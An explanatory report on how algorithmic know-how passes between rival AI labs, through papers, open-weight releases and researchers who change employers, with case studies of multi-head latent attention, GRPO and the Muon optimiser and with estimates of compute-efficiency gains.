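# How much algorithmic know-how already spreads between rival AI labs

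## What AI labs know that their rivals might not

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete on chips, data and algorithmic know-how, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. If three leading labs merged and pooled their techniques, a method that all three already used would add nothing, however valuable it was. The number of techniques new to any of them would depend on each lab's private know-how, the part that its rivals do not yet have.

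Labs do keep some research details from their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, the outside evaluator, had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. The redactions don't show whether those competitors had already worked out the same things, and Anthropic itself may not know.

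### What counts as know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, defines "algorithmic insights" as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. It sorts these insights by the stage at which a lab applies them.

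Training insights change how a model learns. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, relates the words of a passage directly to one another instead of processing them one at a time, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Post-training insights improve a model that has already learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare answers and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper or better to run. Quantisation, for example, stores the model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory. The categories overlap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, under both training and deployment.

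The definition leaves out chips, raw datasets and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It also leaves out public knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting those weights, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. Know-how would include a new method for cleaning web text, but not the cleaned text itself.

### Why some techniques spread more easily

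According to RAND, four properties determine how easily a technique leaks. The first is size, because one person can remember and repeat a short idea but not a large engineering system. The second is the number of people who need the technique to do their jobs, since each of them could leak it. The third is the medium. A technique may exist in source code, a design document, slides for executives or someone's memory, and often in several of these at once. The fourth is whether outsiders can observe the technique through the product. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, and anyone who used an early one could see that the approach existed. By contrast, a trick that keeps a training run stable may leave no visible sign in the product.

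Two further properties affect how much a rival would want the technique. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or another lab finds it independently. Some advantages last weeks and others may last years.

Techniques can differ greatly in how easily a lab can keep them secret. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a lab with more computation available should enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion, whereas earlier guidance had favoured larger models. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model that demonstrated it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the rule cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time. DeepMind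 published the rule, so it is an open question how easily it could have been kept secret compared with a custom training pipeline.

| Property | The Chinchilla rule | A custom training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| People who need it | Everyone who plans a large training run | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
| Medium | Memory, slides, planning documents | Code, configuration files, the habits of a team |
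| Visibility to outsiders | Partial, if the lab discloses model size and data volume | Very low |
| Transferability | High across similar language models | Low, because the code fits one lab's chips and software |
| Shelf life | Until a rival runs similar experiments | Uneven, since new hardware makes parts obsolete |

A rival could learn the rule from an overheard phone call, but to get the pipeline it would have to copy files and then rewrite much of what it copied. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which is transformative but compact enough for someone to reveal in conversation at a party.

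### Four levels of knowing

A rival may learn that something is possible, learn the idea behind it, obtain a working recipe, or acquire the skill to run that recipe. A technique can spread at one of these levels while staying private at another.

Knowing that something is possible helps a lab decide where to focus its experiments. When OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of how well the company's successive base models predict text, he acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Rivals can learn from the figures how much progress is achievable, but not the method for achieving it.

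RAND's analysts argue that someone who obtained the core idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have gained a way to improve every language model they went on to train, though not a usable model.

A lab that knows about a method may still not know the settings it needs, such as how fast the model should learn, how much data it should process at each step, and which sources to mix and in what order. These settings can determine whether the method seems to work. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent, an older training procedure, once each step used more than 128 examples. Researchers had long thought the procedure inherently worse for transformers than its successor, Adam, but the paper cites later work that found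 only a very small gap between the two once the settings were right. A lab that had heard of the method but lacked the settings could have tried it and wrongly dropped it.

A training recipe can fail when another team uses it, even if it is fully written down. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, rebuilt a series of public training recipes, and their version of GPT-3 had sudden instabilities on one public dataset. Diagnosing such a failure takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people have not written down and often could not fully write down. For example, an engineer may recognise a bad training run from the shape of a curve without being able to state the rule.

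How much a lab gains from any of this also depends on its absorptive capacity, or its ability to use what it learns. That ability depends on the lab's own staff, compute and experience. A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to a group without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, though such a group might sell the recipe to someone better equipped. Frontier labs have plenty of all three, so a sentence describing a method may be enough for them to start useful work, while a small company would need the code and some of the people who wrote it.

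Counting what a merger would pool is harder because labs can know a technique at different levels. All three labs may know the idea while only one has made it work at full scale. A count of recipes might then show a large gain from merging, even though a count of ideas would show none.

### Measuring know-how in units of compute

Researchers usually express the value of a technique by how much computation it saves. Compute efficiency is how much performance a lab gets from a given amount of training computation. Suppose a lab can use 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training, and finds a method that reaches the same performance with half as many, an efficiency gain of 2. If the lab still uses all 10²⁵ operations, it gets a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ with the old method. That larger figure is the lab's effective compute, which is its actual training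 computation multiplied by the efficiency gain.

Gains of this kind partly overlap, because different techniques fix some of the same weaknesses. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all of them together delivered 7.9. A lab that acquires a rival's methods should therefore expect a smaller gain than the separate measurements imply.

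The standard estimate of how fast efficiency has risen comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known scaling law,

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training data, E the error that no model can remove, and the other letters constants. They then let "effective" N and D grow exponentially with the year of publication, even where the real N and D stayed the same, and fitted the growth rate to the data. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of a little under threefold a year, and the interval runs from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

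This historical estimate covers only one stage of development. It leaves out post-training and cannot separate better algorithms from better data. In the same analysis, growth in computation accounted for 60 to 95% of the performance gains, so know-how contributed the smaller share. Later documents repeat the figure so often that it looks better supported than it is. RAND's threefold rate rests on it, and the range of two to six times a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also comes from a single 2024 study.

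In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes that his model assumed that every lab had software of the same quality at any given date, "which is clearly false". The estimate therefore describes the field as a whole and does not measure how know-how differs between labs. Ho also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

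Newer estimates vary widely. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year once post-training and data are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers progress from test scores, puts it at about ninefold among the models with the best algorithms, with estimates ranging from 3 to 40. The pace may also have changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computation also lowers that error, so the figure is not a rate of algorithmic progress, but it is a reason not to assume that a rate from 2012–2023 still holds.

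Better data accounted for much of the efficiency gain in at least one direct test. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data brought a 12-fold efficiency gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. They caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare, and that many design changes were useful because they made larger training runs possible. If the result holds at the frontier, much of the know-how worth keeping private concerns how to select and clean text.

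The benefit of a technique can also grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence, and found that the transformer's advantage widened as computation increased. Extrapolating to the large models of 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early transformers, a further 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla rule and only 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. The total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period might be just 20-fold. Two published ideas explain most of the measured gain, but the extrapolation spans roughly five orders of magnitude and the researchers could count only public innovations.

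Some of what looks like new know-how is old know-how applied at greater scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match that model, so the lab records an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tested the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of only 2.5 times.

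How much a company learns from a published technique can depend on the scale at which it tests it. In another of Davidson's made-up cases, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A small company that ran a small test would see almost no gain and might move on. A frontier lab could make the same mistake if it judged the technique only by its small experiments. A rival that had done the large run would then have private knowledge of how much the technique helps at that scale.

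## Papers and open-weight models

When a lab publishes a technique, every rival can read it that day. Research papers usually present one method and the experiments supporting it, while technical reports describe how a lab built a whole model. A lab can also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and still keep its data and training code private.

Releasing a model's weights also reveals its architecture, because users can't run the model without files that specify how its layers fit together. Glenn K. Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* lists such details for a model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in 2026. The model has 61 layers and 384 "experts", sub-networks of which only eight process any one token (a word or part of a word). Lockwood classes it as a derivative of DeepSeek-V3, a model from another Chinese lab. The weights contain no readable record of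 the training texts, their order in training, or the designs that the lab tried and dropped.

Technical reports disclose some training settings that a rival would otherwise have to find by experiment. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the learning rate for the whole main training run. The rate climbs to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until the model has trained on 10 trillion tokens, and falls to a tenth of that value over the next 4.3 trillion.

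DeepSeek disclosed much less about its data. The corpus had 14.8 trillion tokens and a larger share of mathematics and code than its predecessor, but the company did not say how large. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) divides the pretraining data only into public information from the internet and licensed datasets.

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, lists four domains of training text but not their proportions. It gives more detail about one technique, in which a language model rewrites reference text in varied styles. Moonshot compared training ten times on the original text with training once on each of ten rewritten versions. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, was 23.8% with the original and 28.9% with the rewrites. A rival can learn from this that rewriting helps, but still has to work out which texts to rewrite.

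If Patel and Han's finding about the value of better data holds for large models, open labs are giving the most detail about the less valuable part of their know-how. Buck and Anders also list data mixes among what open-weight developers keep secret, in *How useful is the information you get*. They doubt that the omission matters much to outsiders doing AI safety research, but they don't address what a competitor would want.

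Failed experiments mostly stay private too. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million and noted that this excluded its earlier research and test runs. Its report describes the final design but gives little detail about the alternatives it rejected. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so other labs' publications evidently don't save them most of that work.

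### Multi-head latent attention

A transformer writes one token at a time, and many attention heads working in parallel compare each new token with all the earlier ones. For every token, each head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The head matches the new token's query against the earlier keys to compute a weight for each earlier token, then adds up their values using those weights. Since the earlier keys and values do not change, the system keeps them in memory as the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and can become the main limit on long documents. Earlier attempts to shrink it made heads share keys and values, but those models performed worse than ones with full attention, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

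DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024. The method compresses the information about each token, h, into a short vector c, from which the model can recover the keys k and values v of all the heads:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c,

where the W's are matrices that the model learns in training. The cache holds c in place of k and v. The model does not even have to rebuild the keys, because comparing a query q with W₂c gives the same result as comparing W₂ᵀq with c. One small extra key, which all the heads share, carries the token's position.

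DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention of that size would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention stores 576, which is 57 times fewer: 512 for the compressed vector and 64 for the position key. Over 61 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the cache shrinks from about 512 gigabytes to 9. DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs comparably to ordinary attention.

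Other groups could build on the method because DeepSeek had published the equations and the weights. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) adapted it to models trained with other kinds of attention, and *AMLA* (2025) implemented it for Huawei's Ascend chips. Moonshot adopted the method for Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025, fourteen months after DeepSeek-V2. Moonshot took less time than that to learn the method, since a lab can usually change its architecture only when it starts a new model. The evidence for this adoption is unusually good because Moonshot acknowledged the source in its report and anyone can check the design in the weights.

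Moonshot copied only part of DeepSeek-V3's design. It kept the 61 layers and eight active experts per token, but raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the attention heads to 64. Moonshot needed its own experiments to discover that 128 heads were a poor choice for its purposes. In those experiments, doubling the number of heads lowered prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2%. With a text of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the computation needed to run the model by 83%.

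DeepSeek itself replaced latent attention about two years after first publishing it. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, combines two newer forms of compressed attention instead. At a million tokens, the larger version of V4 needs a tenth of the cache memory of DeepSeek-V3.2, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*.

### GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Each reward needs a baseline for comparison, because a reward of 1 means little on a question the model always gets right. The standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the expected reward as the baseline and trains a second network to predict it. That network is usually about as large as the model, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation.

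DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the second network. The company described it in February 2024 in a paper on its mathematical model DeepSeekMath. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where G is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose the model answers a mathematics question four times and only the first answer is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

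| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Two other terms in the procedure limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from a reference copy.

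*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3's base model, using 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. During training, accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper gives the learning rate, the strength of the drift penalty and the number of steps. GRPO's formula is short enough to remember, but a rival also needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computation, which DeepSeek names as the key to getting reasoning out of a pretrained model.

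Publication also let outsiders find faults. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers agree. If one answer in sixteen is correct, for example, its advantage is 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. Dropping the division removes that bias, but it also reduces the weight of questions the model rarely solves, which may be the most useful. DeepSeek and its rivals could read the criticism and test the change.

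Other researchers adopted GRPO. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) used it to train a language model on the board game Go and called it "widely used". Such evidence depends on what researchers choose to disclose. A model's weights show which attention mechanism it has, but they don't record which reinforcement learning algorithm was used to train it. An outsider cannot tell from a closed lab's product whether the lab uses GRPO, a variant of it or something better.

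### Muon

An optimiser is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW, the usual choice for nearly a decade, sets the size of the change separately for each weight. Muon instead treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It keeps a running total of recent gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the error, and then evens out the total's strength across its different directions. If the total were a matrix with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Muon would replace both entries with numbers close to 1. This lets the layer also learn from weak signals that a strong one would otherwise outweigh. Muon does the evening-out approximately, using the Newton–Schulz method, a short series of matrix multiplications that runs quickly on AI chips.

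Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, and several collaborators published the training method Muon as a blog post and open code. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported that the method improved the speed record for training a small model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 1.35. Frontier labs train at a far larger scale, and the method needed further work before it could be used there.

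In early 2025 Moonshot used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the lab modified Muon by adding weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and adjusting the size of the updates. Moonshot released the model and intermediate versions from the training run.

Some researchers still doubted that Muon would work for much larger models. *Dion* (2025) estimated that, with existing implementations, Muon would have added 278 days of computation to the training of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. Jordan had estimated the overhead for a run of that size at 0.5%. Much of the difference came from engineering, because existing code made many chips repeat the same calculation. The published method did not settle how best to divide that work among them.

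Moonshot then met a different problem when it trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon. The largest attention scores passed 1,000, which usually makes training unstable. One common remedy, normalising the queries and keys, does not work with latent attention because the model never rebuilds the full keys when it runs. Combining the two borrowed techniques had created a problem that neither publication solved.

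Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention head after every training step. If the limit is 100 and one head reaches 400, QK-Clip halves that head's query weights and key weights, which brings the score back down to 100. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. It published the algorithm and the model's weights in July 2025.

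By then Muon was spreading to other labs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models that used it. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW in 2024 but names Muon in its model card for V4. Moonshot, which had taken latent attention from DeepSeek, had helped to prove Muon at scale. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes how a smaller team building a Portuguese language model adopted Muon after a trial on about 25 billion tokens. PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models, now offers both Jordan's version and Moonshot's, and engineers can choose between them with a single setting.

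Estimates of Muon's benefit differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites a claim of roughly twofold compute efficiency. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same prediction error. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW in training runs of up to about 5 × 10²² operations, and its advantage grew as each step processed more data. Training Kimi K2 took around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. That run is good evidence that Muon can stay stable at large scale, but it can't show how much Muon saved because Moonshot did not train a second K2 with AdamW.

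### What closed labs can take without giving back

Nearly all the known adopters are organisations that publish their work. If a closed lab switched to Muon without disclosing it, there would be no public record, so the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from these histories does not show that they ignored the techniques. They can download the same weights and read the same reports as everyone else, and they do not have to publish what they add.

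Epoch AI argues that labs with plenty of compute can copy labs with less just as easily as smaller labs can copy them, especially when the smaller labs release their models. It also suggests that a shortage of compute pushes labs to try risky ideas, because a failed experiment costs more at the scale of the largest training runs. A closed lab can therefore wait for an open one to take the risk. For example, Moonshot's training runs exposed Muon's instability, and its richer competitors could read about the fix without paying for those runs.

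Know-how also spreads from closed labs to open ones, though the closed labs decide how much to publish. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which it considers among the most notable AI innovations. Even when a closed lab publishes, its closest rivals may learn little. Buck and Anders report that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. The paper mostly confirmed what those two companies already knew, though many smaller labs learned something new from it.

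Closed labs that merged would gain little from sharing public techniques, because each lab already has access to them. A partner that had made GRPO work in a very large training run could still save the others months of developing their own recipe. The merged company would gain more from knowledge that even open labs withhold, such as data mixtures and records of failed experiments.

A closed lab would usually gain more know-how from merging with another closed lab than with an equally skilled open one, because it can already download most of the open lab's designs. Merging with the open lab would still give it that lab's data work, knowledge of its unpublished failures and the experience of its staff.

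### Slower and thinner publication

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. Staff found it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques or work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products, and the change caused friction with some researchers. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publication and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

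By a rough calculation, a lab that is six months behind on every technique needs about 1.6 times as much compute to match the leader, given the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated. At the faster rate that Ho now thinks likely, it needs about 3.2 times as much. DeepMind's embargo should put its rivals at a far smaller disadvantage, since it covers only some of one company's papers and rivals have other ways to learn.

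Leaving details out of a paper protects a technique for longer than delaying publication does. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters and the share of training text from each source, including 60% from filtered web pages. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training method and data, citing competition and safety. The GPT-3 paper gives more detail on data mixtures than the DeepSeek and Moonshot reports of 2024 and 2025, even though OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights.

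### Changing policies on open weights

Companies have moved both towards and away from open release. In a July 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models, partly because outside developers would help improve Meta's own. According to Epoch AI, Meta then backed away. Meta reportedly discussed dropping the open-weight Llama 4 Behemoth in favour of a closed model, and reports in early 2026 suggested that its next generation would also be closed. By April 2026 the company was planning to offer open versions "eventually". Epoch AI also saw signs that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the best-known open-weight families, was leaning further towards closed releases.

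DeepSeek's success, by contrast, led other companies to release their weights. After DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, several Chinese labs did the same with their own models, and Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models by releasing ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek as a reason. AIwire (2025) explained Moonshot's release of Kimi K2 as an attempt to win the trust of developers worldwide and to make up for limited access to chips. In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4's weights and code under the permissive MIT licence.

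Moonshot's next large release was Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company sold access as soon as it announced the model in July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A delay like this gives a lab some time to earn money from a model before competitors can inspect its weights.

OpenAI took a more limited step in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can inspect their architecture, but OpenAI kept its flagship models closed, and those may use a different design. Counting open releases therefore overstates how much frontier know-how becomes public, because a company can choose to release models that reveal little that its rivals don't already know.

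A return to closed models by Meta or Alibaba affects only later work, because competitors keep the weights they have already downloaded and can still learn the designs from them.

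## Researchers who change employers

A lab can leave its data mixtures and failed experiments out of its papers, but the people who worked on them may still join a rival. Hiring them gives the rival access to some of the know-how that even open labs withhold.

### What a researcher brings

Suppose a researcher moves from one frontier lab to another after three years of working on pretraining. She knows which ideas worked well enough to be used in her old lab's best models, and she can remember many of them without files because they fit in a sentence or two. She can't remember the code, and her new colleagues would have to write their own version and find settings that suit their chips and data.

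A researcher who changes labs also knows which ideas failed at her old one. If that lab spent a month on a design that failed in large runs, her new colleagues can skip that work. But this knowledge can mislead. A method may have failed only because of its settings, as stochastic gradient descent did, and a newcomer who is sure it doesn't work may talk a team out of trying it again.

A researcher who changes employers also takes her sense of which experiments matter, which is hard to write down. Small tests can wrongly predict how a method will perform in a large run, and someone who has watched many methods succeed or fail at full scale learns which small results to trust. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, describe a similar skill in engineers who learn "what works, what breaks, and how to recalibrate" through constant trial and error, little of which is documented.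 Such judgement could save a lab a lot of computing power, since experiments can use more of it than the final training run.

A researcher who changes employers can also tell her new lab which former colleagues built a particular system, and she may persuade some of them to follow her.

Her list of current methods goes stale as her old lab replaces them, while her judgement about experiments may stay useful for years.

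American law lets a researcher who changes employers use some of what she knows and protects the rest as trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the lawyer Sarah Tishler, explains that a company suing under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act must show that it had a trade secret and took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. General skill, such as knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run, isn't a trade secret, and neither is common knowledge in the field. Unpublished source code, new model designs and proprietary training data can be. A confidential recipe can stay protected even if the researcher has it only in her memory, though her old employer would struggle to prove that she had used it.

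### How many people move

Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. It included research scientists, research engineers and machine-learning engineers. It left out interns, non-technical staff, managers and executives, including the senior managers who often have the widest view of a lab's plans. Nolan, who reported the results, cautions that public information may miss some people in the included roles.

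| Lab | Period | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

These ratios depend on how many people a lab hires as well as how many it loses. If two labs each lose 100 researchers in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22, even though the same number of people have left each lab with knowledge of its methods.

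Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's analysis, 60% went to three direct rivals, which could be learning from them. Anthropic took 25%, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%.

Zeki also found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers and 15.6% of its joiners. Zeki calls this a net loss, but the percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If DeepMind hired about two people for each one it lost, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 who left. DeepMind's know-how would have spread to other employers while it acquired some of theirs.

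Earlier figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire appear in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Of the employees they had hired over the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Not all of those who left will have gone to competitors.

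In both datasets, Anthropic gains more people from its rivals than it loses to them. If those people bring know-how with them, Anthropic should know more about its rivals' methods than they know about its own, and it would learn less from a merger than its partners would. The imbalance may be smaller than the ratios suggest, because one well-informed departing employee can be enough to pass on a short idea that hundreds of colleagues also know.

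### Some consequential moves

In June 2026, Google lost two prominent researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper went to Anthropic. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic.

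Shazeer would have known design choices in Gemini that Google has not published. DeepMind did publish a paper on AlphaFold2, so Anthropic could already read about the method. But Anthropic also gained several people who had worked on AlphaFold2 together, and as a group they may remember things that none of them could reconstruct alone. By Zeki's count, 13 of the paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind.

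Meta recruited especially aggressively in 2025 for a new superintelligence group. Wang and colleagues cite reported offers of $200 million to $500 million to leading researchers, and Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, mention reports of packages worth billions. Meta hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

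Such offers are weak evidence that Meta was paying for its rivals' techniques. A company that hires a famous researcher also gets years of future work and a name that attracts other recruits, and it may also want to weaken a competitor. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired three former employees, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, from Thinking Machines. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had seen a chance to disrupt the start-up's fundraising.

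People who return to an old employer can carry know-how both ways. The three researchers took their experience of OpenAI to Thinking Machines and came back with whatever they had learned there. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, reportedly also returned to OpenAI a few months later, to work on using AI to improve AI. Axios describes the frontier labs as a tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool.

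Other researchers leave to start companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop. A start-up starts with its founders' knowledge but may lack the computing power to use much of it. If its staff later join a bigger lab, as happened at Thinking Machines, they can take that knowledge to a company with the computing power to use it.

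Chinese labs mostly don't take part in this exchange of researchers. Kahn and Goldman point out that DeepSeek and Moonshot have built competitive models even though they don't compete for the same people as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The two labs' success suggests that a lab can come close to the frontier without recruiting from the leading labs, at least when it can read papers and learn from those labs' products.

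### Whether techniques follow the people

A count of job changes can't show whether anyone used a former employer's technique. Economists have looked for more direct traces in other industries.

*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), by Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut, traced patent citations to important semiconductor inventions. Patents cite earlier inventions, so citations give a partial record of who learned from whom. The study found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley, and that engineers' moves between firms influenced this local transfer. The same method would miss much of the important knowledge that spreads between AI labs, because techniques that a lab keeps secret do not appear in published patents.

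*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer, found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than their counterparts in computer clusters outside California. Rates in the industry elsewhere in California were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law had some effect. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans. The study is good evidence that people in the industry moved quickly between companies, but it did not measure what they taught their new colleagues.

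Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Tambe and Hitt (2014) of how much companies gained by hiring experienced IT workers from companies that used IT heavily. The gain was equivalent to 20 to 30% of the returns that the former employers made on their own investment.

Wang and colleagues used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map workers' moves between over 16,000 American companies. They then estimated how a company's output depends on its own resources and on the AI investments of the firms it hires from. After they accounted for the number of workers, the benefit from those firms' investments appeared to be two to three times as large for AI as for traditional information technology.

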